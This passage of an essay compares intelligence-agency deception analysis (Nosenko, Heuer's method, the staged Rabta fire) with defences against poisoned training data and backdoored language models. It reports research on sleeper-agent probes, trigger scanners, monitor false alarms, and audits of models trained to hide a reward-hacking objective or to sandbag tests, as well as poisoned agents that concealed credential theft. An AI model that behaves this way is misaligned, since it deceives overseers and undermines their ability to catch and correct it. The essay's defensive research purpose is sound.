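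Angleton came to regard virtually every major Soviet defector or volunteer as a plant. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, reports that this suspicion harmed operations against the Soviet Union for almost two decades. The search for a traitor also permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers.

Angleton had reasons to worry, however. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer he had worked closely with, turned out to be a Soviet spy. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too, but concludes that he did more harm than good. Tennent Bagley, who had handled Nosenko, went on arguing that Nosenko was a plant. According to an introduction to Heuer's study, clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames,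 a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow.

The officer whose report cleared Nosenko relied mainly on the value of his information, which the KGB seemed unlikely to have given away. The same test would be dangerous for training data, because an attacker can copy good examples without giving up anything valuable and mix poisoned ones among them. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, adding clean examples made the backdoor harder to detect.

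### Why alertness can help the deceiver

Heuer doubted that making analysts more alert to deception would protect them. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An analyst who is warned about deception, but not told which reports are false, trusts all the evidence less.
2. The less the analyst trusts the evidence, the more the conclusion depends on what he or she already believed.
3. Deceivers usually reinforce existing beliefs. They did so in 79 percent of the cases in Whaley's 1969 study.
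4. The reports that look suspicious will therefore be the ones that contradict the deception, and these are the true ones.
5. The alert analyst dismisses true reports, keeps the false ones and ends up more thoroughly deceived.

Suppose a staff is 80 percent sure of something false, which is odds of 4 to 1. It receives a planted report that is four times as likely if the belief is true, and a genuine report that is eight times as likely if the belief is false. Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives:

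| What the staff does | Odds for the false belief | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both reports | 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 | 67% |
| Dismisses both | 4 | 80% |
| Dismisses only the genuine one | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| Dismisses only the planted one | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 33% |

General suspicion leaves this staff worse off than trusting everything. It gains only if it suspects the right report.

The argument most often fails at the third step. If the staff's original belief is true and the deceiver has to change it, the same stubbornness protects the staff. The first step fails if the warning is specific. If the staff is told to check whether a radio operator asks for a garbled message to be repeated, that check may expose a captured operator, whatever the staff believes about him. Heuer also concedes that a warning can help analysts who have never considered deception, because it may send them back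 to evidence they had overlooked.

The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi instead recommended giving more weight to concrete signs of an attack. He studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, and found that in each case leaders had discounted such signs because they conflicted with their assumptions. Heuer thought this might well be good advice, but pointed out that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases in which leaders rightly dismissed alarming signs as bluff. Following the advice every time would produce more false alarms.

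A language model faces a similar difficulty if its operator only tells it to distrust documents. It then has to rely more on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or itself poisoned. An instruction to compare a report's date and origin with other records gives the model something it can check.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one document in 1,000 is planted, and a detector catches 95 percent of planted documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a million documents, it flags 950 of the 1,000 planted ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about 2 percent of the 50,900 flagged documents are planted.

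The detector would have to flag only about one clean document in 1,000 for half of the flagged documents to be planted. A second detector with the same error rates as the original could re-examine the flagged documents. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 27 percent of the documents that both flagged would be planted. That share would be lower if both detectors looked for the same odd features.

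Whether 2 percent is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Accusing the people who wrote them would be wrong 98 times in 100, but a developer with plenty of web text can delete them all and lose only 5 percent of the clean data. That would leave 50 of the 1,000 planted documents. An attacker who needed 250 to get through, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, would have to plant about 5,000.

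An intelligence service can't discard reports so freely, because the 5 percent of clean documents that a detector flags tend to be the unusual ones, and the first true report of a surprise attack is unusual. The 95 percent figure probably also comes from tests on known kinds of poison, and an attacker can keep rewriting a document until the detector passes it.

Some planted data get past even well-informed filters, as *Phantom Transfer* showed, so other researchers examine the finished model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft use the fact that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests whether any fragment changes the model's output and internal activity as a trigger would. It recovered working triggers from a range of language models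 without knowing in advance what to look for. But it needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send the model questions can't use it.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models trained to misbehave after a trigger. In more than 99 percent of comparisons, a simple classifier scored a prompt that set off the bad behaviour higher than a harmless one. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and warned that this might have made them unusually easy to detect.

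The rarity of attacks is a problem for these tools too. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, an operator would get about 173 false alarms for each real one. Blocking every flagged command would be safe but would interrupt the agent about once in 58 commands. If a person had to approve each flagged command, they would soon approve them out of habit.

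### The staged fire at Rabta

Heuer's own answer was to change how analysts reason. According to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (2018), he first found the case against Nosenko persuasive, then found the case for him better, and began to wonder how both could seem so convincing. He decided that each side, like a lawyer, had picked the evidence that suited it. In response, he developed analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which analysts compare several explanations with the same evidence. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, describes it as an eight-step procedure that leaves a record of how the analyst reached a judgement.

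The method's best-known success concerns a factory at Rabta, Libya, that the United States said was making chemical weapons. On 14 March 1990 Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the factory. The Pentagon called the damage "massive", and in *Mystery Blaze At Rabta* an American intelligence analyst told Time that the plant was finished. Bruce says a CIA analyst who had just taken a course on deception used the method to show that Libya had staged the fire. The published evidence is enough to reconstruct how the eight steps would apply, but not to reproduce the analyst's own work.

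**1. Listing the hypotheses.** Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, suspected that Libyan incompetence caused the Rabta fire, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cheney Suspects 'Incompetence' in Libyan Fire*. Libya blamed foreign sabotage. An unknown Libyan opposition group claimed responsibility, according to JTA's *Israel, U.S. Deny Role in Rabta Fire; Unknown Libyan Group Takes Credit*. Libya might also have exaggerated a small fire or staged the whole thing.

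The second step is to list the evidence, including what analysts would expect to see but don't. Terrill's *Libya and the Quest for Chemical Weapons* mentions reports that large numbers of old tyres had apparently been moved to the plant. The head of the company that ran France's Spot satellite said its images showed the black areas were "mostly paint".

**3. Build a matrix.** The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis:

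| Evidence | Accident, heavy damage | Sabotage, heavy damage | Small fire, exaggerated | Staged fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and blackened walls | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ambulances at the scene | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Libya blames foreign states | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Black areas mostly paint | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Little real damage in satellite images | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
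| Old tyres brought to the plant | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Depends when | Fits |

**4. Refine the matrix.** The analyst can drop the top three rows, however dramatic the smoke looked, because evidence that fits every hypothesis can't help to choose between them. Accident and sabotage conflict with the same evidence, so the analyst can merge them into one hypothesis of heavy damage.

**5. Draw tentative conclusions.** The method favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Heavy damage is now very unlikely.

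**6. Testing how far the conclusion depends on a few items.** Whether the fire was staged or exaggerated depends largely on when the tyres arrived. If they arrived before the fire, Libya planned it, but if they arrived afterwards, Libya may have been exploiting a small accident. Terrill thought the fire was almost certainly a hoax, but accepted that an exaggerated small fire was still conceivable.

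**7. Report all the hypotheses**, with their relative likelihood, and not only the winner.

**8. The assessment should name future signs that would change its judgement.** Major rebuilding would suggest that the damage was real, but little activity at the plant would prove little, because Libya might have slowed production to support its story. Shortly after the Gulf War of 1991, Libya announced that the plant was reopening.

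Libya also had a motive. President Reagan had said in December 1988 that the United States was considering using force against the plant. An Italian official quoted in NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* thought Libya had started the fire to ward off an attack.

The case is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. American officials were voicing doubts by late March, and in April the French company reached a similar conclusion from much poorer images than the CIA's. The White House said on 18 June that the fire was most likely a hoax. Good pictures might have exposed the paint whatever method the analysts used. Bruce, who tells the story, helped Heuer teach the course. One of his accounts dates the success to March 1990, and the other to shortly after the course first ran in 1985, years before the fire.

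The method also has a weakness that matters especially for deception, because it eliminates hypotheses that conflict with the evidence, and almost no evidence conflicts with "the enemy arranged all this". An analyst using a matrix would have found little evidence against the master plot. Analysts can reduce the problem by making the deception hypothesis specific. For example, "Libya painted the walls" predicts paint, and images of collapsed roofs would have counted against it.

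### Tests of the method

The evidence from experiments is mixed. In a study published in 2000 and described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that the method offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

Later results were less favourable. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour their first hypothesis, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis.

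In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) trained one group of working intelligence analysts in the method, then asked them and an untrained group from the same cohort to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses. The untrained group was slightly more accurate, although the trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 percent.

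These results don't show that the method fails against deception, because the 2018 task contained no planted evidence. A matrix may be worth keeping as a record that colleagues can check, but there is little evidence that it makes experienced analysts more accurate. Averaging would be easy to do with AI models, but it would help less if the models shared a poisoned source, because their errors would be in the same direction.

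### Units built and dissolved twice

Heuer also suggested a permanent staff to look for deception. He thought one analyst could not be expected to make the strongest case both for and against a complicated Soviet deception. According to Bruce, who worked in such units, the United States set them up twice, and neither lasted.

William Casey, who became director of central intelligence in 1981, had served in wartime intelligence and was fascinated by deception. President Reagan ordered a stronger effort against Soviet deception in 1983, and Congress pressed for it too. The CIA set up a group of fewer than ten analysts, and a committee coordinated the work across agencies. A seven-day course began in 1985. Many operations officers resisted because they were still recovering from Angleton's suspicions and thought the threat was imaginary.

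After Casey left in January 1987, the CIA reassigned the group's analysts and used their posts for other work. It later dropped the course, claiming a lack of interest. James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared this to a navy that didn't teach its sailors to swim, and he ordered the agencies to rebuild. A new committee oversaw a 1998 assessment of how foreign states hid things from American intelligence and deceived it, and then a strategy for countering them. From 2002 to 2015 a graduate programme trained more than 750 people. But most of the other work was declining by the early 2000s, and Bruce describes it as nearly comatose soon after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons.

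Bruce gives three reasons for the later decline. The work combined collection, analysis and counterintelligence, so managers never knew where to put it. Its success in training ordinary analysts encouraged the idea that every analyst could do it, which made specialists seem unnecessary. And major deceptions come to light so rarely that more immediate threats always seemed to deserve the money.

Bruce also writes that the unit was unpopular, because exposing a deception means showing that colleagues had fallen for it. At Rabta, for example, the new analysis contradicted published reports. Money wouldn't solve this problem. Bruce still prefers dedicated units, or small cells of specialists attached to other teams, to spreading the expertise among ordinary analysts. He thinks spreading it is perhaps the weakest choice without strong support from managers.

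Bruce is arguing for his own profession, and he gives no figures for how many deceptions the units caught or how many false alarms they raised. The history is better evidence of why such units disappear than of how well they work. A team that looks for poisoned data will have the same difficulty justifying its budget, because a year without a discovery could mean that nobody attacked, that the defences worked or that the team missed every attack.

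### Red teams and human reviewers

A red team can avoid that uncertainty by planting the faults itself. If it plants 20 in a system and the defenders find 12, the defenders learn roughly what share of such faults they can find. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to attack military vehicles and drones in a similar way, but it has no published results, so the most informative evidence comes from exercises on civilian language models.

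In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that an army would struggle to find a hidden objective in a model it bought without access to the training data.

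A second exercise went worse for the defenders. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The investigators could not reliably tell these from the honest models. Training a model further on a correct example brought out its full ability, but sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

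Both groups of investigators knew they were in an exercise, where a planted fault is far more likely than in ordinary work. An inspector who checks 1,000 sound models before reaching a bad one will probably be less thorough. Success in an exercise also depends on which faults the red team thinks to plant, so a defender who finds 12 of its 20 faults may still find none of an enemy's.

A human reviewer sees each decision as it happens and usually has seconds or minutes, rather than days, to judge it. The reviewer can catch a fault only if they see something that differs from normal. The poisoned agents that Pallakonda and colleagues tested didn't mention the stolen credentials in their replies, so a supervisor who read only the replies would have approved them all, while one who saw the commands might have noticed the theft.

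People also differ in how readily they overrule a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no enemy had planted the errors, so the results are weak evidence of how many planted errors a trained officer would catch.

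An army could test its reviewers with a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A commander could mix known decoys and altered reports into reviewers' training cases. If one case in 50 is a test, reviewers see faults often enough to stay attentive, and the commander can count their mistakes. The training would also need to include genuine reports that look suspicious, and reviewers would need to lose marks for rejecting them. Otherwise the easiest way to score well would be to distrust everything.
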